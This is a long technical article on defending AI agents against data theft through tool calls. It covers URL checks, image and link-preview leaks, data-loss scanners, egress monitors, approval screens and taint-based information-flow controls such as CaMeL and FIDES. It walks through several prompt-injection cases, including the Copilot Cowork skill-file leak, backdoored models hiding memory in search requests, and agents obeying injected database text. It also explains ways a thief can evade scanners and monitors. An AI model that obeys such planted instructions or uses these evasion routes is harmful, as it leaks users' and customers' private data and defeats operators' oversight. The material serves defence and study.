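OpenAI uses a different test of origin, described in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026). A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts records public web addresses. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, OpenAI checks whether the crawler has seen that exact address. ChatGPT can load the page or image if it has, and otherwise looks for another site or shows the user a warning. OpenAI asks for confirmation of every link to sites that have asked not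 to be catalogued.

OpenAI considered limiting calls to a list of well-known sites but found two problems. Many trustworthy sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first address can miss the real destination. A strict list would also produce so many false alarms that users would learn to click through them. The proxy described earlier solves the redirect problem by checking the address at every step, but it doesn't reduce false alarms.

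Paul's method would have needed more preparation against ChatGPT. A page that exists only for one visitor is not in the crawler's index, so the thief would have to publish all the links in advance and wait for the crawler to find them. Anyone with an established website could do this without much difficulty. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that 36 indexed pages can represent every letter and digit, and that OpenAI acknowledges this method in its own paper.

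Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or answering repeat visits from a stored copy so that the site does not receive them. The effect depends on how many pages the thief has. With 36 pages and at most one visit to each, there are about 10⁴² possible sequences of visits, including shorter ones, so a session can leak at most 140 bits, a little over half of a 256-bit key. A thief with thousands of pages hardly ever needs the agent to visit one twice. The restriction is therefore useful against small sites, but limiting leaks to large ones also requires a cap on the number of fetches, such as max_uses in Claude's tool.

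The index also suits the support agent poorly. A tracking address that contains a customer's parcel number should not be in any public index, so OpenAI's rule would treat every such address as suspicious. An allowlist that includes the courier's site works better for this agent, while a check of origin is more useful for an assistant that reads news and reference pages.

Either kind of rule helps only where developers apply it. Rehberger reported the leak through image addresses to OpenAI in early 2023, and OpenAI added its first protection that December. He later found that the Mac and iPhone apps lacked it. OpenAI says the check now covers page visits in its Atlas browser and both searches and page visits in its Deep Research agent. If every product has to call the check separately, developers can forget to add it to a new one. A proxy that all products share avoids this problem, provided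 the products can't reach the internet any other way.

### Data that leaves after the call

A tool call can pass the gateway's check and still cause a leak later. This happens when the agent puts private data in an image address or link in a message, and another program contacts the outside server at that address when it displays the message. Such a message is an indirect sink. The sandbox's proxy cannot stop the leak because the request comes from the reader's browser, email program or chat service.

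Images are the most common case, and both Superhuman and Salesforce leaked data through them. Link previews in chat services also leak data, as in the leak through Anthropic's old Slack server. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent people can operate through chat apps, is exposed by default when used through Telegram.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, leaked files through messages to the user's own account. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks permission before sending an email or posting in Teams, the company's chat service. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed in May 2026 that it skips this step if the recipient is the user. These messages could contain images from outside servers, and opening a message in Teams or Outlook sent the image's address to whoever ran the server.

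The stolen data consisted of download links, which Copilot Cowork can obtain and which let anyone who has them download a file without logging in. A link of perhaps a few hundred characters can give away a file of any size, so capping the message's length would hardly have reduced the loss. PromptArmor put the instructions in a skill, a file of reusable directions that users add to the agent, and asked for a review of the week's work. The attack succeeded in all five trials. The message's contents did not appear in the agent's record of the task, even when the user expanded it.

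Five trials is a small sample, and PromptArmor chose the set-up itself. Its attack still worked on Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against that model on a standard test of prompt injection. The difference probably comes from the skill file. The user had installed that file as a source of instructions, so the model could reasonably follow it. An operator should not rely on a low benchmark score when malicious text can arrive through such a trusted route.

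Administrators can stop Copilot Cowork from obtaining the download links by blocking downloads from selected sites or downloads of files with a certain label, but users can then open those files only in a browser, not in Word or Excel. Removing outside images from the agent's messages would have blocked this route for data theft with less disruption to users, but only Microsoft could make that change.

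### Tying the destination to a recipient

Most of these leaks went through a permitted domain to a recipient nobody had checked. For services with accounts, the most direct fix is to restrict the destination to the operator's own account, as Anthropic did for Cowork. If the support agent needs cloud storage, the proxy should remove any credential the agent supplies and add the company's. A request made with a thief's key then either fails or puts the file in the company's storage. The company's account must not have public folders, though, or the thief could collect the file from there.

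A proxy can make the binding even narrower. In an example from Cloudflare, the proxy adds the sandbox's identifier to the path of every file the agent requests from storage, so one sandbox cannot read another's files. The same proxy can change its rules during a session. An operator could allow software downloads while the sandbox starts, then block the download sites before the agent begins work. This would remove most of the risk in a long list of allowed sites such as GitLab's.

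For email, the equivalent is a fixed recipient. The agent writes the text of a reply, and the email tool sends it to the address on the customer's record. The tool should not use the address the message came from, because a thief can write in and claim to be someone else. If that happens, the real customer gets an unexpected email about a parcel instead of the thief getting the reply. A fixed recipient also stops an overeager agent from emailing 500 customers' details to the courier.

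Fixing the recipient is not enough if the thief is also a customer. He could submit a ticket that makes the agent look up five other people and send him their details in its reply. The lookup tool therefore has to use the same customer number as the email tool, and the harness should take that number from the ticket system rather than let the agent choose it. The agent also must not be able to change the email address on the record, at least not in the same task. Customers who have lost access to their old address will then need help from a person.

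Blocking indirect sinks requires controlling what the recipient's software loads. The simplest method is to send replies as plain text, which cannot contain images, and to switch off link previews where the chat service permits it. If replies need a company logo, the email tool can add it from a fixed template after the agent has written the text. Email services that load images through their own servers to hide the reader's location do not prevent a leak, because those servers still request the full image address, including any data in it.

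Links need similar treatment, since a customer may click on one. The email tool can remove every link from the agent's text and insert the courier's tracking link itself, using the parcel number in the database. The tool would then support only tracking links, and each other kind, such as a link to a returns form, would need its own template.

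## Checking and reshaping what a call carries

Fixing the recipient determines who gets the support agent's reply, but the agent still decides what the reply contains. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes an agent that writes all its steps as a program before it reads any outside text. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry cannot change whom that agent emails, but they can still change the text of the email. The operator therefore needs some control over content too, through the tool's design, automatic checks in the gateway or a person who approves the message.

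### Narrower tools

The email tool accepts up to 2,000 bytes of free text, enough for ten customer records. The support desk could lower the cap to 500 bytes, then replace most of the text with a template. The agent would pick one of eight standard replies and a delivery date from the next 32 days, and could add a note of up to 100 bytes. The choice of reply carries 3 bits, the date 5 and the note up to 800. If the tool drops the note and copies the date from the courier's tracking data, the agent controls only the 3 bits in the choice of reply.

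| What the agent can choose | Most bits per email | Emails to leak a 256-bit key | Emails to leak one customer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 bytes of text | 16,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 bytes of text | 4,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply, date and 100-byte note | 808 | 1 | 2 |
| Reply and date | 8 | 32 | 200 |
| Reply only | 3 | 86 | 534 |

These figures don't account for the timing of the emails. The key still fits in the 100-byte note, so it becomes hard to steal only when the free text is removed.

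Eight standard replies will not answer every customer, so the agent can pass the remaining tickets to a person, or draft a free-text reply that a person approves. Free text then becomes the exception, which makes it easier to check.

The operator can also restrict which columns a database tool returns, besides limiting each lookup to one customer's row. If the parcel task needs only a name and a parcel number, which take up about 40 of the record's 200 bytes, a quota of five records exposes 200 bytes per ticket instead of 1,000. The restriction has to cover searching as well as reading, because an agent that cannot see phone numbers but can search for customers by the first digits of their number can work out the whole number one digit at a time.

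Agents often put more private data into a call than the tool needs, even when nobody is attacking them. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave 20 everyday tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Between 81% and 88% of the resulting tool calls contained unnecessary private data. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced this to 36% for GPT-4o but only to 76% for Llama. Those models are now old, and newer ones may share less.

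Li and Xu built a program that rewrites a call's arguments before the tool receives them. It can remove a field, make a value less precise, substitute a made-up value or shorten a value. For example, an agent asked for the weather near a user's oncologist sent the weather service the full name and address of a cancer hospital. The program reduces this to "New York, NY". It scores each call by adding up S × E × N for every private item it finds. S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company without a data contract. N is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. The hospital's name scores 4 and its street address and postcode score 3 each, so removing them lowers the call's score from 10 to 0.

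In a test on 307 calls from the three models, the program reduced the total score by 81% to 92%. The actual protection is weaker than that, because the score counts only the items the program detects. Its patterns found 43.5% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding a language-processing tool raised this to 73.9%. In a separate test in which the calls ran, 16 of 20 tasks gave an equivalent result. The other four were map searches that lost the address they needed.

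Email was again the hard case, because the schema marks the body as required and the basic program therefore left everything in it. Li and Xu then had GPT-4o judge whether the task needed each private item in the text, which removed all the unnecessary items that the program had detected in 14 test emails. This check takes about 800 milliseconds, compared with 2 for the basic program. It also sends private data to the company that runs the judging model, unless the operator hosts the model. Li and Xu did not consider prompt injection. Their results show how to reduce careless sharing, but a hijacked agent would probably be harder to restrain.

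### Scanning for known data

Where a call must still carry free text, the gateway can scan it with data loss prevention (DLP) software. This searches outgoing content for known kinds of sensitive data, mostly through pattern matching, exact matching or entropy tests.

Pattern matching looks for data in a known format, such as payment card numbers. These usually have 16 digits, the last of which is a check digit calculated from the others. A scanner that tests the check digit ignores nine out of ten random 16-digit numbers but wrongly flags the rest. Names and street addresses have no fixed format, and some data is sensitive only because of what it implies. For example, the name of a cancer hospital is public, but in a question about someone's appointment it suggests a diagnosis.

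Exact matching compares the outgoing text with the operator's own data. The gateway stores a hash of every customer's email address, phone number and street address, and checks each message for those values. This suits the support agent, because the gateway can permit the details of the customer who wrote in and refuse everyone else's. Common surnames would cause constant false alarms, so it is better to require two matches from the same record, such as a surname and a street. The hashes also need a secret key, because anyone who obtained plain hashes of phone numbers could recover the numbers by hashing every possible one.

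An operator can also plant text solely for a scanner to recognise. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) hid cryptographic identifiers in documents so that a filter at an AI service could detect them if someone uploaded the documents. The filter raised no false alarms. Marks made only of invisible or look-alike characters survived ordinary copying but not deliberate attempts to remove them, while documents that also carried the mark in their choice of words kept it 97% of the time. A gateway that cleans up text should check for such marks first, because the cleaning may erase them.

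An entropy test flags text that seems random, as keys and encoded data usually do. It calculates H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the text made up of character i. English prose scores about 4 bits per character, and a long random string of letters, digits and two punctuation marks approaches 6. However, a string of n characters cannot score more than log₂ n, so a random 16-character password scores at most 4 bits, about the same as prose. The test also flags harmless password-reset links, because they contain long random strings.

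| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Card numbers, email addresses | Names, facts that imply something private | A parcel number that resembles a card number |
| Exact match | Listed values, copied unchanged | Misspelt, translated or encoded values | Two customers at one address |
| Entropy | Long random strings | Short secrets, data in ordinary words | A password-reset link |

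All three checks compare the text with something the operator already knows, so a hijacked agent can evade them by rewording the text while keeping the information. For example, a reply that describes where a customer lives without giving the address matches no pattern or stored value. Language models are good at this kind of rewording. A scanner that judges meaning can catch some of it, but Raz and colleagues note that such scanners cause more false alarms.

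Encoding can also hide private data from a check. Li and Xu tried ten ways of disguising private data, and their program detected nine of them after they added a decoder for one common encoding. It missed data split across several fields because no single field contained enough to recognise. An operator can add a decoder for every known encoding, but the agent and the thief can still get data out using a single encoding the operator has not thought of.

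In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the internal activity of models that were covertly encoding data in eight ways. It also recognised a ninth way, which it had never seen, with near-perfect accuracy. But how often it mistook harmless encoding for theft ranged from never on Qwen-7B to every time on Phi-3.5. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

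### What to do with a match

A scanner that finds private data in a call can refuse the call or alter what it carries. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway at a payments company that scans text before it reaches an outside model provider, using fixed patterns and a detection model that takes the surrounding words into account. Depending on the use, the gateway blocks the request, removes the sensitive parts, or replaces each sensitive value with a realistic substitute and restores the original in the response. The paper claims only that this reduces exposure, not that it catches every sensitive value.

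Replacing sensitive data with invented values is often better than blanking it out. *SlotGuard* (2026) explains that replacing a file's location with the word "PATH" protects the location but leaves the agent unable to write a valid call that uses it. For the support agent, the gateway could replace the customer's name and address with invented ones before the model reads the record, and restore the real ones only in an email to that customer. If a hijacked agent then added the address to a web request, the thief would receive the invented one.

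The direction of the scan also matters. Microsoft's draft gateway specification describes detailed scans for passwords, personal data and suspicious web addresses, but applies them to what tools return to the agent. For outgoing arguments, it requires only a built-in check for "dangerous patterns", which it does not define. The default response to a match is to block, and email addresses count as personal data, so a customer record containing one would not reach the support agent. An operator would have to relax that rule for the lookup tool and add a stricter one for outgoing calls.

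False alarms also limit how strict a scanner can be. Li and Xu's program detected private data in four of 20 harmless test cases and rewrote two of them. At that rate, a help desk that answers 50 tickets a day would have five replies altered needlessly. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested scanners that check documents before an agent reads them, and several pattern-based ones flagged harmless files as readily as files with injected instructions.

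### Metere's egress monitor

Metere's monitor, published in May 2026, is meant for data that scanners cannot recognise. Instead of trying to detect every hidden message, it rewrites outgoing text so that hidden messages do not survive, and limits how much suspicious content each destination can receive. Text passes through up to ten stages, of which four are the most important:

1. The monitor normalises the text. It deletes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, and puts spaces and the order of data fields into a standard form.
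2. It blocks passwords and keys, along with any value that the operator's software tagged as sensitive when it entered the system.
3. It estimates how much hidden data the text could contain. A block of n random-looking characters counts as 6n bits, the most it could carry.
4. It charges the estimate to a ledger for the destination. The ledger is a leaky bucket, which works like the token bucket but holds bits instead of calls. When it is empty, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages to that destination.

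Suppose the ledger for one destination holds 250 bits. A 256-bit key written in 43 characters counts as 258 bits, so the monitor blocks it. A thief could send the key in two halves, but would have to wait for the ledger to refill between them.

Other stages target messages hidden in ordinary language. One replaces synonyms, contractions and passive sentences with standard forms, so that the choice between variants conveys nothing. Alternatively, a language model can rephrase the entire message. The monitor can also release messages at fixed intervals to prevent leaks through timing.

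Metere first runs most of these stages in an audit mode, which records what they would have done but changes nothing. Only normalising and blocking secrets take effect immediately, because he considers them harmless to legitimate messages. That is probably true for English, but Persian spelling uses one of the invisible characters that the monitor removes, and replacing look-alike letters could garble a customer's name in Cyrillic.

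To test the monitor, Metere wrote programs that hide random bits in a message and others that try to recover them after the message passes through it. He ran 20 trials for each hiding method and setting, then calculated the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits. This measure is 1 bit per bit sent if the receiver recovers everything and 0 if the receiver can only guess. On average, the default setting reduced capacity by 60.2%, and enforcing every stage's rules reduced it by 100%.

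The 60.2% is an average across different methods of leaking data. Of the nine methods with published results in the default setting, the monitor stopped five completely and had no effect on the other four, although it recorded every attempt. (Those nine results average 55.6%. Metere says his mean covers eleven methods, so two seem to be missing from the table.) A thief would use one of the four methods the monitor did not stop, so the default setting reduces the possible loss much less than the average suggests.

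The 100% result has weaknesses too. Metere chose the hiding methods himself, and his company, Enclawed, sells the software that contains the monitor. A list of synonyms can only neutralise the synonyms on it, and he didn't benchmark the stage that rephrases whole messages, because its output varies. The result is useful evidence that the monitor stops the methods it was built to stop, but we can infer little from it about whether the monitor would stop a new method invented by an attacker.

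Full enforcement also has drawbacks that the benchmark does not measure. Metere acknowledges that it can alter or cancel legitimate code, tables and attachments, and that fixed release times keep users waiting. He gives no figure for how many ordinary messages this would affect. For a support desk that can use templates, removing free text is simpler and doesn't depend on anticipating how a thief might hide data. The monitor makes more sense for an agent that has to write long, varied messages.

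### Filters that look the wrong way

Many operators already filter the text their agents retrieve. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) tested whether such filters also prevent leaks, using models they had tampered with. When a question contained certain ordinary words, the model looked up stored information about the user and sent it out in what looked like a search request. It did so in more than 94% of cases in every configuration.

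The researchers tested filters that rank search results by relevance and two products that screen them for malicious content, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. None prevented the theft, because they are designed to check what a search returns, and the private data was in the outgoing request. The thief's server replied with ordinary, relevant answers, and about 99% of them passed the filters.

Zhang and Pei recommend four controls, none of which they tested:

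- Allow web tools to contact only approved hosts, with quotas for each tool on the volume of data and on the entropy of the parameters in web addresses.
- Check the arguments of every call for long unreadable strings and for data from the agent's memory, even if the call looks like a normal search.
- Separate tools that read private memory from tools that write to the network, so that one run cannot use both without explicit permission.
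- Verify where a downloaded model came from, and test it for hidden triggers by examining its tool calls as well as its answers.

The entropy quota is the least familiar of these. The method for calculating it is unspecified, but it matters. If the gateway scores text by how random it looks, an agent can use less of the quota by writing in ordinary words. It is safer to count the most information the characters could carry, about 3.3 bits per character in a string of digits and 6 per character in any other string. A 12-digit parcel number then uses 40 bits, so 100 fetches a day need a quota of 4,000 bits. A thief who used the whole quota could take about 500 bytes, or two and a half customer records, compared with 80 records under a quota of 100 fetches alone.

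### What a reviewer needs to see

No scanner can reliably make some judgements, such as whether a long reply to an angry customer reveals too much. A person can, but only with the right information. Microsoft's gateway shows the approver the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments, and refuses the call if nobody has been assigned to approve it. It doesn't show the approver what the user asked for or where the data in the message came from.

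*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is not enough. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Injected instructions make the agent copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made it.

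The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four versions of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
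| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The last version also did better than the log, but with 20 people per screen the difference could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse). The last version gave no advantage when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. Microsoft's approver sees roughly what the second group saw, and that group approved 43% of the harmful requests.

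Hossain and colleagues conclude that an approval screen should quote the user's original instructions, show the exact call that will run, state its overall effect and link each claim to the evidence. The gateway should check the call again if its arguments change after approval. For the support agent, the screen might show the customer's question, the recipient, the full text of the reply and a sentence such as "This email contains the addresses of two other customers." The full text has to be visible without scrolling sideways, because the WhatsApp demonstration hid the stolen messages beyond the edge of the window.

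Even the best screen is a weak defence against repeated attempts. If a reviewer approves 24.2% of harmful requests and judges each one independently, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.758⁵, or 75%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route when someone refuses permission. A refusal should therefore stop the task and send the ticket to the security team.

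### Reviewers who stop looking

Half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, so they expected to find harmful ones. At a support desk, only one request in a thousand might be harmful, so reviewers are more prone to approving requests out of habit, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session lasted. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, but this is less likely to explain the decline within a session, which compares testers under the same conditions.

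*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from real work, based on 11,429 reviews of AI agents' code by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The study could not rule out that the agents' code had improved, and reviewing code is a slower and more careful task than approving an email.

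People also avoid prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or misusing files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that frequent approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so a long run of approvals does not show that the agent is safe.

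The most practical remedy is to ask people for approval less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first refuses actions on a forbidden list, then permits those on a low-risk list, and sends only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much harm they could do and whether they can be undone. An email cannot be recalled, so a person should review a free-text reply, but a template sent to the customer's own address can go out automatically.

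If each review takes 33 seconds, as in Hossain and colleagues' study, approving all 50 of the support desk's daily replies would take nearly half an hour. If templates cover 45 of them, reviewing the other five would take under three minutes. Anthropic's figures give some reason to expect reviewers to take more care when they face fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of Claude's proposed plans, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

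The operator can measure whether reviewers are still paying attention by occasionally inserting a fake harmful request, as Anthropic did, which the gateway will block whatever the reviewer decides. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals.

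## Tightening limits after private data is read

A fixed quota limits the support agent's fetches equally before and after it opens a customer's record, although the agent cannot leak a record it has not read. A quota high enough for browsing public pages is too high once the agent has a customer's address.

A better limit depends on taint, a label that follows data from its source. The strict rules then apply only after the agent has read private data, so they interrupt less work and need fewer human approvals.

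### A quota that drops after a lookup

Suppose the gateway lets the agent make ten fetches per ticket, from any public website, and send one email to the customer's address on file. When the lookup tool returns a record, the gateway marks the session as tainted before it passes the record to the model. From then on, the agent may fetch only the tracking address that came with the record, and only once.

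A customer asks whether a strike has delayed her parcel:

| Event | Private records in the session | Fetches left | Emails left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ticket arrives | 0 | 10, any site | 1 |
| The agent fetches a news page about the strike | 0 | 9, any site | 1 |
| The agent looks up the customer | 1 | 1, tracking address only | 1 |
| The agent fetches the tracking page | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent emails its reply | 1 | 0 | 0 |

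Suppose a thief submits a ticket telling the agent to look up five customers and put their details into web addresses on his site. The agent can still read the records, but the gateway then blocks the fetches. If the agent visits his site before the lookup, it has nothing to send except the ticket he wrote. With a fixed limit of ten fetches per ticket, the agent could have sent him 1,650 bytes, more than enough for all five records.

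The first ten fetches still carry some risk, because an honest customer's ticket may contain private details and a web page may contain injected instructions. A strict operator would mark the session as tainted when the ticket arrives, so the tighter limit would apply from the support agent's first fetch. The rule is more useful for an assistant that researches a question on the web and then opens internal files, because its quota for outside calls can drop to zero when it opens them.

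Unlike a content scanner, this rule still works if the agent translates or encodes the data. The gateway marks the session as containing private data, so it doesn't have to recognise that data in the outgoing text. The mark has to stay until the session's context is gone, and anything the agent saves for later needs it too. Otherwise, the agent could save a customer's address to its long-term memory and send it from a new, unmarked session.

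### Labels on each piece of data

One mark for a whole session is crude, since a single lookup makes the courier's opening hours as restricted as the customer's address. Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data, combines the labels when the data mixes, and checks the result at the sink. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976, long before language models. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted it to agents at Microsoft, using two kinds of label:

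- **Confidentiality** lists who may read the data. Only people who may read both x and y may read a text that draws on both, so readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).
- **Integrity** records whether an outsider could have influenced the data. A text that draws on trusted and untrusted data is untrusted.

Before sending a message, the software checks that every recipient is among the message's permitted readers. If Ann's record has the readers {Ann, support desk} and Ben's has {Ben, support desk}, only the support desk may read a text based on both. The software would refuse to email that text to Ann, even if it only hinted at something in Ben's record. This also stops a customer who tries to steal other people's details by asking for them.

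A separate check lets the agent take consequential actions only if they are based on trusted data. Costa and colleagues point out that the readers check alone doesn't prevent a hijacking, though it limits what the hijacked agent can disclose.

A language model's output is hard to label precisely. Software can trace which values went into an ordinary program's result, but any part of a model's context may have influenced any word of its answer, so the safe assumption is that all of it did. Under that assumption, a single outside email makes everything the agent does after reading it untrusted. Two systems published in 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, deal with this by hiding untrusted data from the model that makes the decisions.

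### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL around two models. A privileged model plans the work and sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. A quarantined model reads outside text but cannot call tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how the system would handle a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder:

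1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program gets the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The quarantined model may return only something in the form of an email address.
3. The interpreter records that the address came from the email and is therefore untrusted.
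4. Before the email tool runs, a policy checks the recipient. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

Willison had proposed the two-model design in 2023, but his version lacked the last two steps. Without them, a malicious email could have made the quarantined model return a thief's address, and the program would have sent the message there.

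CaMeL guarantees that outside text cannot add a step to the program. Such text can still change a value the program uses, but the policies determine where that value may go. The privileged model never receives the private data, so an operator could use an outside provider's powerful model for planning and run a smaller quarantined model on its own machines.

The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, but a support desk's requests come from strangers. The operator would have to supply the trusted request, such as "answer this ticket", and treat the ticket as data. The privileged model then has to plan without access to what the customer wrote. Its program could have the quarantined model sort the ticket into one of eight categories, with a prepared branch for each.

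### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, keeps the usual loop in which a model, the planner, chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something about the hidden data. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner has a quarantined model check for such a request and allows only a yes or no answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and participants into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool. The answer comes from untrusted text, but an operator can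 reasonably let the planner act on it because one bit is too small to contain an instruction.

FIDES checks the labels before every tool call. It guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, meaning that private data cannot flow directly into a call whose recipients aren't allowed to read it. The guarantee depends on correct labels and doesn't cover what an observer can work out from the sequence of calls.

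The step-by-step approach uses far more tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The two versions completed a similar share of tasks, but the token overhead was 1.88× for the CaMeL version and 29.6× for the FIDES version, which resends the full history to the planner at every step.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary office, banking, travel and chat tasks, which researchers combine with injected instructions. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The completion rates below are simple averages of the benchmark's four environments, without attacks:

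| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with its checks switched off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | 0 | 50% |

The injection counts exclude cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had scored wrongly, such as calls the policy had blocked. Hiding data in variables stopped most attacks, and the label checks stopped the rest.

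The loss of usefulness was 34 percentage points with GPT-4o, though Costa and colleagues describe it as modest. Their most favourable figure, a loss of 6.3%, comes from OpenAI's o1 reasoning model with the label checks switched off. Better models do help, as o1 raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68% with the checks on.

The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. An operator who wrongly trusts a database field that customers can fill in would lose the protection against attacks placed in that field.

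Papers differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL's published code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw.

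The set-up may explain part of the disagreement. CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so it needs an exact description of the format. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add these descriptions to the tools before CaMeL performed reasonably well. Even then, on a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

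### Separating read tools from send tools

An operator can get some of the same protection by using separate agents to read private data and to send data out. For the support desk, one agent would have the lookup tool but no way to contact anyone outside, and the other would have the email tool but no access to the database.

Using one agent to read private data and another to send messages works only if what the first can pass to the second is tightly restricted. If the reading agent can pass on only a customer number, a standard reply and a date, an ordinary program can do the sending, which leaves no second model to hijack. Free text can carry stolen records along with instructions to send them to a thief.

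Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen even if every agent runs CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarising job applicants. The coordinator used one agent to read a database and another to send messages. All three agents used GPT-5.2. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent treated this instruction as data, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner trusts requests, so it added an email to the outside address.

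The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into two parts. The first is the instructions, which the receiving planner reads and which must not depend on any tool's output. The second holds everything that came from a tool, with its labels attached, in variables the planner cannot read.

The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attacks for each model and set-up:

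| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, so this benchmark can no longer measure what CaMeL adds for the best models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as proof of immunity, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. The case for using CaMeL with such models therefore depends more on its guarantee than on these scores.

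The tests also ran without any policies on where data may go. They show that outside text could not change the agents' plans, but provide little evidence about leaks through a call already in the plan, or about how many more tasks would fail once an operator added such policies.

### What labels cost

The biggest practical problem is that labels spread. With label checks, the ordinary agent's completion rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20%, because the first outside message it read made the rest of the session untrusted. FIDES reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In one task, the user had already named the channel, but the agent listed all the channels, which needlessly made the session untrusted. FIDES also deliberately blocks the many banking tasks that ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, because it cannot distinguish a genuine bill from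 an injection.

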